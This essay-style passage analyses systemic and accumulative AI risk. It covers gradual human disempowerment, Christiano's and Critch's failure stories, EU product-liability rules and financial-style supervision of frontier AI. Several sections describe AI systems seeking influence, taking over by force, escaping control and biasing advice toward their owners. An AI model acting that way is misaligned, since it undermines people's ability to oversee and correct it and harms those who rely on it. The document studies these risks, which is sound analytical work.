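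Kasirzadeh answers that earlier civilisations collapsed in a less connected world, whereas today a failure in one region can quickly affect all the others, as with COVID-19. She explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would last. The pandemic is even evidence of recovery, since world output fell by about 3 percent in 2020 but passed its previous level the next year.

A stronger reply is that survivors might face obstacles that earlier societies didn't. They would have less coal and oil near the surface, and engineered pathogens might still be spreading. They could also have the equipment and knowledge they needed but be unable to organise themselves to use them, a danger that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. But survivors would also inherit libraries, tools and vast amounts of refined metal. It is hard to say whether these advantages would outweigh the obstacles, but the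 obstacles don't show that recovery would be impossible.

Accumulated disruption could also cause permanent harm through politics. A frightened population might accept an emergency government, which could then use existing surveillance systems to stay in power. Grey and Segerie count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential outcome. This outcome is more plausible than extinction in one respect, because it does not require almost everyone to die. But past dictatorships have ended, so anyone making this argument would have to explain why AI would make the next one permanent.

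Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated disruption leads to a catastrophe, though not necessarily an existential one. This version doesn't depend on the last premise and is considerably easier to defend. A collapse that killed a tenth of humanity would be among the worst events in history, even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century.

### Vulnerability in research on global catastrophe

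Researchers who study other global dangers had already looked beyond single causes. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas argued that the field concentrated too much on hazards, such as an asteroid or a superintelligent machine. They wanted equal attention to vulnerability (the weaknesses that let a hazard do damage) and exposure (how many people and things it can reach).

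In a long blackout, the hazard is the loss of power, the vulnerability is hospitals' lack of generators, and the exposure is the number of people who rely on the grid. In the example with resilience points, the size of the blackout stays the same over thirty years, but vulnerability rises until a blackout is fatal. The example leaves out exposure, which affects whether the damage is permanent. If some regions don't depend on the failing systems, their people can help the others recover.

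*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin et al., 2018) sorts dangers by the critical system they threaten, how they spread around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit them. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the critical systems include electricity and finance, the damage spreads through networks and markets, and distrust prevents a joint response. The classification is useful because it points to separate remedies. Spare transformers, for example, would protect the electricity supply even if distrust persisted.

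In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) describe two strands of research as still having little contact and propose a framework that connects them. One strand studies how risk emerges within a complex global system, using terms such as systemic risk and polycrisis. The other studies the worst possible outcomes, such as extinction.

Arnscheidt also contributed to *Global systemic risk*, by Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues, which describes three ways the global system can produce catastrophic risk. Dangers such as AI, climate change and nuclear war can interact, small local shocks can cascade, and slow stresses can erode resilience. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis includes all three. In *Global systemic risk*, however, AI is only one of several dangers, so it could make a catastrophe more likely without being its main cause.

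*Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*, by Beard, Holt and colleagues, sets out to assess what climate change adds to the risk of global catastrophe, including through its indirect and systemic effects. The same approach would suit AI better than asking whether AI will cause a collapse. For instance, one could estimate how much longer a pandemic response would take if a health ministry had to counter AI-generated rumours, and then how many more people would die.

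### The dispute over priorities

The accumulative hypothesis also bears on a dispute about which harms deserve attention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI already poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have made similar complaints.

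*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this "distraction argument" with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, and leads companies and politicians to focus on the future. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

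Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before AI. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased text from training data may do nothing against an AI system that escapes human control.

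Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so critics may not regard the paper as neutral. The California example is also weaker now that the state has adopted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk that leaves out discrimination. The EU Code of Practice's list of mandatory risks leaves it out too. These rules show that legislators sometimes treat catastrophic risks and other harms very differently, though they don't prove that talk of extinction pushed other harms aside.

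*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best direct evidence. It reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks from AI, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

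In the second experiment, however, headlines about existential risk lowered people's rating of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear in the third, larger experiment.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from this study that the distraction claim is simply untrue. The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and most people can easily worry about two things at once. A legislature with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with one grant to award, can't divide its resources so easily. The study is therefore good evidence about public concern but provides little evidence about how institutions divide their time and money.

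People who regard an AI takeover as the main danger could raise the opposite objection, that a broad idea of systemic risk draws attention away from it. The EU unit that evaluates models has few staff, so an expert who is studying the slow erosion of trust is unavailable to test whether a model would resist being shut down. A broad category also lets a company report progress on the risks that are easiest to reduce. The objection has some force for a small regulator, but it is a better reason to assign the tasks to different bodies than to ignore one of them.

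Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that present harms from AI can grow into existential ones, so she rejects the choice between addressing one or the other. She warns that separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps in which damage can build up unnoticed. She proposes combining central oversight of the most advanced AI with a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings.

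Some measures reduce both present harms and the risk of existential catastrophe. A power company that can run its grid by hand is better protected against ordinary outages, criminals and hostile AI systems. Methods for explaining a model's decisions, which researchers first developed partly to detect unfair treatment, may also help reveal dangerous behaviour. Other measures address only one of the two problems. Checking recruitment software for bias does little to prevent an AI takeover, and screening orders for synthetic DNA does not protect job applicants from unfair rejection. Shared causes therefore reduce the competition for resources between the two kinds of work but do not remove it.

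Defending action on present harms mainly by linking them to extinction also carries a risk. A sceptic who doubts that a collapse would be permanent could then dismiss the case for action too. But the parents who wrongly had to repay their benefits suffered a serious injustice, whether or not such cases ever add up to a larger harm.

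## Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control of their future while hospitals, banks and power grids keep working. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described this danger as gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's labour, taxes, consent and attention. AI could replace each of these, and competition rewards those who replace them early. Human influence could therefore shrink until people can no longer regain it, even if no AI system seizes power.

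### Why institutions need people

People influence institutions when they vote, sue or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions can't run without their work. Miners can strike, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines do the mining and the policing, people lose the influence that came from being able to refuse. People may also have less influence through voting and buying, for instance if they let an AI assistant choose their groceries and explain the candidates to them.

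Competition can push companies to replace human decision-makers with AI even if no manager wants people to lose influence. Suppose a supermarket chain makes a profit of 3 euros on every 100 euros of sales and spends 4 euros on the staff who decide what to stock. A rival has AI do the same job for 1 euro. The rival can cut its prices by 3 percent and still make 3 euros, but the chain makes nothing if it matches those prices. It has to replace its staff or lose customers. A law could make both companies keep human staff, but governments compete too, and one that accepts a slower economy or army may fall behind one that doesn't.

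Kulveit and colleagues find a precedent in rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens. Their governments often give citizens little say. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969. Good institutions may therefore survive if they are in place early enough. But Norway still needed its people as workers, officials and soldiers, and AI might replace them in those roles.

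Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. They do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes, so influence doesn't depend on labour alone. One could reply that pensioners live among workers whose taxes and consent the state still needs, and who expect to become pensioners themselves. Nobody can test this reply, because every state so far has needed workers.

### How one loss speeds another

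People who lose influence in one part of society can normally use another to regain it. Voters can tax a powerful company, and journalists can expose a corrupt minister. Kulveit and colleagues expect this protection to fail if people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture at the same time. The table shows the main links in simplified form.

| Domain | What it needs from people | What could replace it | Effect on the other two |
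|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending decisions | AI workers, and AI systems that buy and invest | Automated companies pay more of the taxes and finance more of the media |
| State | Taxes, officials, soldiers and consent | Taxes on AI companies, automated offices and police | Laws favour the companies that supply the revenue and protect critics less |
| Culture | Authors, audiences and shared values | AI-made media and AI companions | Voters and customers find it harder to agree on what to demand |

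In a hypothetical country, a parliament debates a law that would require a human official to approve every eviction. AI companies pay most of the country's taxes and warn that the law would cost them money. Most citizens learn about the proposal from assistants that the same companies run. Few people still work in housing offices, so few know what goes wrong there. The law fails, the companies grow, and the next such proposal is less likely to pass.

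The loop could also run the other way, since people who lose their jobs may vote for limits on AI. Jedlička criticised Kasirzadeh's scenario for leaving out such reactions. He also argues that gradual scenarios, like that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technological progress when unrest could interrupt it. This is a fair criticism of any prediction about how quickly people will lose influence. But an interruption would only delay that loss unless people used the time to change their institutions.

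### Richer but less influential

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis ends in a collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds even if output keeps growing. Suppose an economy grows by 10 percent a year for 20 years, to 6.73 times its original size, while workers' share of income falls from 50 to 10 percent. Total pay would still rise by about 35 percent (0.10 × 6.73/0.50 = 1.35). Most people would feel better off and see little reason to protest.

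Their spending would nevertheless direct a much smaller part of the economy. If the price of land rose as fast as output, workers' pay would buy only a fifth as much land as before, because their share of income would have fallen to a fifth. Food and housing need land, and the owners of data centres and automated factories could outbid workers for it.

Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome existential because the loss of influence would be global and permanent. They add that human flourishing requires substantial resources, so people without influence might eventually lose the means to survive. They consider extinction plausible, but it is the least certain step in their argument. In the example, a tax of 5 percent of output would raise about a third of the economy's original output, or two-thirds of what all workers earned at the start. A rich economy could easily afford to support everyone,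 but that support would depend on people still having enough influence to get the tax passed.

Measures of resilience would not detect such a decline. Power grids could recover from failures faster every year while people had less and less say over how the power is used.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The idea that technology can cause harm without malfunctioning or being misused predates this argument. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the usual division of AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where people use it unethically. They added a structural perspective to examine how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

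One of their examples is the outbreak of the First World War. On one interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to it because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended, and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. AI might similarly raise the risk of war by weakening nuclear deterrence if it helped one state find another's missile submarines. The second state might fear losing its ability to retaliate and strike first in a crisis, even if no weapon on either side used AI.

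The practical test is to ask whether the risk would change if one person or company behaved differently. A more careful engineer can prevent an accident, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if only one agent changed its behaviour. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. The twenty lenders are an example, since one cautious lender could not have prevented the regional credit shortage.

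Structural causes also contribute to accidents. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to brake, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that frequent braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category defined by the importance of structural causes would have vague boundaries. It is therefore more useful to look for structural causes in every case than to treat structural risk as a separate class of harm.

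### Two stories of failure

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, wrote *What failure looks like* (2019), which is often cited as an early account of gradual disempowerment. In the first of its two parts, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, which increasingly differs from what they want. One of Christiano's examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. A police force could reduce reports by discouraging victims from coming forward.

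The first part of *What failure looks like* describes human reasoning slowly losing out to manipulation that improves by trial and error. People "really will be getting richer for a while", and intellectuals will disagree about whether the state of affairs is good or bad. In the second, more violent part, training produces AI systems that seek influence, because such systems tend to spread, and they eventually come into conflict with humans.

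Some readers, including a journalist at Vox, thought the whole story was about human irrelevance and missed the violence. Carl Shulman, a researcher, objected in a comment on the post that its wording hid the end state, in which AI controls the means of force. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication. He expected a robot takeover to follow the gradual phase, perhaps within about a year. He also said he was describing what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues claim that people could lose influence even if developers solve this problem, so Christiano's story supports less of their later argument than its reputation suggests.

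A 2023 taxonomy by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sorts large-scale risks from AI by who is accountable for them. Its first category is harm for which responsibility is so diffuse that no creator of the technology is uniquely to blame. In one of their stories, competing companies adopt software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The companies that automate most do best, and soon they trade mainly with one another. By the time people realise that these companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies then use up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

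Critch calls such a development a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues regardless of who takes part. If one company in the story refused to automate, another would take its customers. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* links this concept to structural risk. It also explains why the story troubles regulators, who usually start by looking for the company at fault.

### Would aligned AI prevent the loss?

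An AI system that truly served its users might warn them if they were losing influence. A government could ask whether a policy would cause people to lose control within twenty years, get an honest answer, and have the system draft a better policy. In his exchange with Christiano, Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse problems such as the manipulation of users for clicks. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* similarly argues that the problem would be solved by corrigible AI, which is roughly AI that lets people correct it and helps them do so.

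Defenders of the argument reply that a warning is not enough. The supermarket chain's AI might explain that automation weakens workers everywhere, but the chain would still go bankrupt if it alone kept its human staff. An assistant might also conclude that only sweeping government reform would help, and no single user could bring that about.

But aligned AI could help groups as well as individuals. It could draft a treaty, find terms every side accepts and check whether each side complies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can sometimes agree to limit a technology's harm. The defenders' reply shows that a bad outcome is possible even with aligned AI, but not that it is likely.

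Whether gradual disempowerment is an alignment problem depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned system must protect humanity's long-term interests, any permanent loss of human influence is an alignment failure by definition, but that definition gives developers little idea how to prevent it. If alignment means doing what the operator intends, people could lose influence even if every system were aligned, because operators compete with each other. The EU's Code of Practice is similarly limited because the loss-of-control risk that it requires providers to assess concerns a model escaping human control, which doesn't cover people losing influence to many models that all obey their operators.

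Relying on AI for warnings has its own danger, which *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies mathematically. The paper models an oracle, an AI system that only gives advice and that many people consider safe because it can't act. In the model, a person's reliance on the oracle changes over time, and the oracle optimises for something other than the person's power.

In a hypothetical case, a woman follows an oracle's advice on one decision in ten. The advice is good, so after a few years she follows it on nine in ten. If the oracle slightly favours its owner's products, the bias now affects nine times as many of her decisions, although the oracle hasn't changed. A safety test in the first year would have missed this increase. The paper says it formally models how the core loop in Kulveit and colleagues' argument unfolds over time. The result is still conditional,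 because a formal model can show how reliance would turn into loss of control but not how quickly real people come to rely on AI.

### Owners and voters

Another objection is that people would keep legal control even if AI did all the work, because they would still own the companies and data centres, and citizens would still have their votes. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people gain power over everyone else. That would be bad, and perhaps permanent, but some people would still be in charge.

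*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people could keep "voting rights and formal authority" while actual power moves elsewhere. It argues that institutions have good reason to remove human judgement if they see it as an expensive bottleneck. Formal authority has outlasted actual power before. Every British law still needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. An investor who owns an automated company could end up in a similar position if she approves every decision because she can't understand any of them.

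The comparison is limited because the monarch's power passed to other people, who wanted it and fought for it. Legal ownership has also proved durable. Shareholders dismiss chief executives, often without understanding the business in detail, because they can see the results. This objection is strongest while owners and voters can still tell good results from bad ones, and it weakens if the AI systems also produce the reports people use to judge them.

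Some critics add that people never had full control. In a liberal democracy, a majority cannot simply close a particular data centre, because laws and courts protect its owner. Anyone arguing that AI reduces human influence therefore needs a baseline for how much influence people had before, to avoid counting the ordinary limits of democracy as losses caused by AI.

### What would count as evidence

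A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment*, a discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, complained that its scenarios and empirical claims were not concrete enough. Useful indicators would have to move one way if human influence were shrinking and another way if it were not. Three candidates are:

- how often laws follow majority opinion when automated companies oppose it;
- how much of a government's revenue comes from taxes on people's work;
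- how often an organisation that tries to take a decision back from an AI system succeeds, and what it costs.

The last is probably the most informative, because it measures whether people can still change course rather than whether they want to. A town that lets software plan its bus routes has lost little influence if it can return to human planners within a month.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for evidence in people's real use of language models. It treats deference to AI as harmful only when the deference distorts people's view of reality, leads them to value judgements that aren't really theirs, or leads them to act against their values. Someone loses nothing by following a chatbot's recipe, but a woman who lets a chatbot decide whether to leave her husband, and later finds that the reasons were never her own, has lost something important.

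The paper also describes how such cases could affect a whole society. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, but their output departs from what people value, important work could increasingly serve other ends. This link between individual cases and society is a hypothesis. Chat records can show that individuals are losing judgement, but not that companies and governments are becoming less responsive to people.

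### Labour's share of US income

The share of income that goes to workers is a convenient indicator because statisticians have measured it for decades. In the United States it is at a record low, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Phillips (2026) shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the share for businesses outside farming has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so the record low is only about one percentage point below that range.

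International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. This is a different measure that covers the whole economy, so the gap between the two figures does not mean that workers lost three percentage points in three months. On this measure, 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half.

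These figures fit Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but labor's share began to fall two decades before ChatGPT, which points to other causes. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November that the share had stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). The economist Gregory Daco, quoted in Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026), attributes the recent productivity gains mostly to older automation, cost-cutting and investment. But he thinks the share could fall below 50 percent if profits remain concentrated in a few firms.

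Economists also disagree about how much of the long decline in labour's share reflects weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how businesses record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). Changes in how income is recorded can lower labour's share without affecting anyone's influence. If a dentist who owns her practice starts paying herself in profits instead of salary, labour's share falls even though she does the same work for the same money.

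Labour's share also measures income, which is only loosely related to influence. The money that doesn't go to workers goes largely to owners, who are also people, and some of them are workers whose pensions are invested in company stock. A falling share could therefore mean that workers are losing influence to investors while humans as a whole lose none. Conversely, if companies kept millions of employees to approve AI decisions that they couldn't understand, labour's share would hold steady while those employees' influence disappeared.

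A record low in labour's share is, by itself, only weak evidence that gradual disempowerment has begun. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it has. Given the long decline in labour's share, she would expect a record low with 90 percent probability if disempowerment has begun and 60 percent if it hasn't. On these rough numbers, the record low should raise her estimate from 10 to about 14 percent. It would be stronger evidence if labour's share were falling fastest in the industries that use AI most, and if governments in the same years were also following their voters' wishes less often.

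## Liability and supervision when no single provider is at fault

The law can respond to harm mainly through liability and supervision. Liability makes whoever is responsible pay the victims, which also gives companies a reason to take care. Supervision gives an authority the power to look for danger and act before anyone suffers. Liability works badly when many AI systems cause harm together, though each is sound, because it nearly always depends on a company having been careless or a product unsafe. Supervision of the system as a whole suits such cases better. Bank supervisors have practised it in earnest since the 2008 crisis, but no authority has that task for AI.

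### Fault, defect and causation

Someone who sues for negligence must prove fault, meaning that the defendant took less care than the law requires. A claim over a defective product requires proof that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that anyone was careless. Both claims also require proof of causation, and courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened anyway without the fault or defect.

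Suppose a bakery goes bankrupt after the twenty lenders in the earlier example all cut credit in the same week. No lender was careless and no scoring system was defective, and causation is also hard to prove. Suppose the local economy, and the bakery with it, would have survived if at least six lenders had kept lending as before. If only one had, the cuts by the other nineteen would still have bankrupted the bakery. Under the usual test, then, no lender individually caused the bankruptcy, even though their combined cuts did.

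Courts have relaxed this test before. In *Fairchild* (2002), Britain's House of Lords let workers with an asbestos cancer recover damages from any employer that had exposed them, even though nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease. But every employer in that case had broken its duty to protect its workers. A relaxed test helps victims who can't tell which wrongdoer harmed them, but it wouldn't help the bakery, because nobody in its case did anything wrong.

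### The new EU rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that enter the market or first go into use after 8 December 2026. The recitals in the text agreed in September 2024, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), classify software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. An AI system released before the new rules apply may still come under them after a major update, because the recitals count a substantially modified product as new.

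The directive makes it easier to prove a defect. Suppose an AI system wrongly puts an emergency patient at the back of the queue, and the delay injures her. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose evidence. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the system was defective. It also presumes a defect if the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries. If the technology is so complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the system works. The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

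These rules are most useful when many institutions share one faulty model. Mondaq's *Defective by design* cites a 2015 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that that particular device was faulty. The new directive's recitals adopt the same idea for products from one series. If sixty hospitals run the same version of a model, a finding against it in one case could therefore help patients at the other fifty-nine, unless the hospitals had configured it differently.

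The directive also helps with some cascades. Suppose a flawed AI agent lets an intruder into a hospital's network, a flawed alarm fails to warn the staff, and a patient suffers 90,000 euros of harm. She can claim the full sum from either manufacturer, which can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. The intruder's crime doesn't reduce what they owe her. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects on a product of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A provider can therefore be liable for a dangerous interaction that it should have anticipated. But the twenty scoring systems aren't connected and interact only through the local economy.

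The larger obstacle is that the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. According to its recitals, purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. Only people can claim, not companies. Neither the bakery owner nor a job applicant rejected by twenty biased systems could recover lost income under the directive, so they would have to rely on other laws.

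A provider also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A failure that emerges only when thousands of agents interact might qualify for this defence. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can show that the public interest justifies it.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the proposal's main provisions would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm.

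The proposal had opponents in both the European Parliament and the Council. Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that its internal market committee considered the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and published the formal notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament a year later that national governments had been very reluctant. He said that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered some of the same issues.

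Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, argues that the Act's fines punish a company without compensating anyone. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the parties divided in October 2026. Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability law, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari thought the AI Act was enough. The Green politician Kim van Sparrentak also wanted the law to cover testing and development.

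The break-in at Hugging Face supports van Sparrentak's demand. Hugging Face is a company, so it can't claim under the product liability directive, and a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Risto Uuk similarly told Jahangir (2026), in the interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that neither people nor businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments go wrong.

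The withdrawn directive would have made it easier to link fault to harm, but in the bakery's case there was no fault. Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's home. That comparison suits a faulty model, but the twenty scoring systems are more like working chargers that overload the grid when everyone plugs in at once.

### Paying by market share or without fault

Courts have sometimes made companies pay without proof that their product harmed the claimant. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued the makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, which had caused cancer in some daughters. Many companies had sold the same drug, and after decades few women could find out whose pills their mothers had taken. California's Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. A company with 10 percent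 of sales would pay 10 percent of the damages unless it proved it couldn't have supplied the pills. In a similar case in 1992, the Dutch Supreme Court went further and let victims claim the full amount from any one maker.

This approach could work for AI if several providers sold models with the same dangerous flaw and nobody could tell which model had produced a particular answer. It would not help the bakery, because the lenders' systems were sound, whereas the DES makers had all sold a harmful drug. To hold the lenders liable, a legislature would have to impose liability that requires neither fault nor a defect.

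A company that is liable only for carelessness has no reason to change anything once it has been careful enough, even if its use of a popular model adds to a common danger. If it had to pay for part of the total damage even when it had been careful, it might choose a less common model or reduce its lending more gradually.

Setting each company's share of liability is difficult. Suppose the damage in millions of euros equals the square of the number of lenders that cut credit together. Twenty lenders cause 400 million in damage and nineteen would cause 361 million, so each lender adds 39 million. If the twenty split the bill equally, each pays 20 million, about half the damage it could have prevented by staying out. If each pays the full 39 million, they pay 780 million in total, almost twice the damage. When harm grows faster than the number of companies involved, no equal division both compensates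 the victims exactly and gives every company the right incentive.

To avoid liability for cutting credit, lenders might also keep lending to people who can't repay, which is how some banking crises begin. Insurance would be hard to arrange too. An insurer can cover a thousand scattered houses against fire because few burn in the same year, but a shared failure would bring all the claims at once.

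A compensation fund avoids some of these problems, because companies pay in beforehand and victims don't have to identify who is responsible. Oil importers finance such a fund for tanker spills. The product liability directive allows member states to set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims who can't recover damages from anyone. These schemes cover only harm from defective products. An AI fund for harm without a defect would need a new law, a list of covered losses and a basis for the levy. The bakery's loss would be hard to include, because some businesses fail in every recession.

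### How supervisors watch the financial system

The bakery has no one to sue under liability law, but a supervisor might have foreseen the credit cut. Since the 2008 crisis, financial authorities have used three main tools to protect the system as a whole.

Financial regulators designate banks whose failure would do unusual damage. The Financial Stability Board lists about thirty worldwide, based on their size, links to other institutions, complexity, international business and how hard they would be to replace. These banks must hold extra capital equal to 1 to 3.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

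Supervisors also run stress tests, in which many banks estimate their losses in the same imagined crisis. A similar test would suit the twenty lenders. A regulator would ask all of them to run their scoring systems on the same borrowers after an imagined rise in unemployment. Suppose each lends 50 million euros a year and every system cuts lending by 30 percent. Each lender would lose only 15 million in business and might assume that competitors would serve the rejected borrowers. The regulator would see that total lending had fallen by 300 million, from one billion. It could then estimate the resulting defaults and run the test again to check for a feedback loop.

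The third tool is a capital buffer that grows in booms. Under Basel III, the international standard for bank capital, the suggested buffer depends on how far credit, as a share of national output, has risen above its long-run trend. The buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points, then rises evenly to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10. If credit is at 156 percent of output and the trend is 150, the gap is 6 and the buffer is 1.25 percent. A bank with 100 billion euros of risk-weighted assets would need another 1.25 billion in capital. Supervisors can release the buffer in a downturn so that banks keep lending, as the Bank of England did in March 2020. This would help the bakery if its lenders were short of capital, but not if their systems rejected it for other reasons.

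None of these tools is reliable. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list of systemically important banks when it collapsed in March 2023, yet the US government protected all its depositors to stop the panic from spreading. Rising interest rates had ruined the bank, but the Federal Reserve's main stress scenario the year before had assumed very low rates. A common test can also make institutions more alike, because each has a reason to adjust its models until it passes.

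### Direct oversight of technology suppliers

Banks also depend on technology companies that bank supervisors traditionally didn't oversee. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the European authorities for banks, insurers and securities markets designate technology suppliers as critical. The criteria come close to a legal test for structural dependence, because they cover how a large failure at a supplier would affect financial services, which institutions rely on that supplier and how easily they could replace it.

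The authorities' first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Oracle, IBM and others, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud depended on both companies, but only Microsoft was on the list.

The overseers can demand information, inspect suppliers and issue recommendations. A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. Suppliers don't have to follow the recommendations, but national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using a supplier.

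Britain has a similar system. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate critical third parties, and the regulators' rules for them took effect in January 2025. The rules include standards for resilience, testing and incident reporting. A year later the Treasury had not designated any companies, and a House of Commons committee urged it to act on AI and cloud companies.

Both systems protect finance. If a hospital and a bank use the same cloud service, the hospital may benefit from improvements the bank's supervisors obtain, but those supervisors don't have to consider how an outage would affect patients.

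### Mehta's proposal for frontier AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the banking tools to the most advanced AI. It applies them to models that AI companies use internally for research, testing and production. Companies often use their most capable models internally before selling them, and Mehta notes that the law covers this use least.

A government clearinghouse would first collect reports from company staff, outside testers and independent researchers about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model was escaping control. It would rank the reports and send them to expert groups on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and stolen or sabotaged models. Each group would have agreed in advance how to respond. The clearinghouse's staff could also notice when the same trick had defeated two companies' safeguards in the same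 month, which neither company could see alone.

In the United States, Mehta would have the Commerce Department's export control bureau handle the legal side and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, handle the technical side. Neither has the power to demand such reports, so the reporting system would start as a voluntary trial.

Mehta's main measure of exposure, called effective compute-at-risk, multiplies three numbers:

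exposure = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the number of operations used in training. Autonomy and reach are both between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for the most autonomous and the most widely deployed system in the industry. In Mehta's invented example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and lets about 400 researchers use it as an agent. The model has many tools, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is only 0.15, though not lower, because it can write to software that other systems use. The result is

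3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

The company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the values for autonomy and reach could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, which give about 6.4 × 10^25. That is above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10^25, and the model is in that tier only because the company's disclosure was incomplete.

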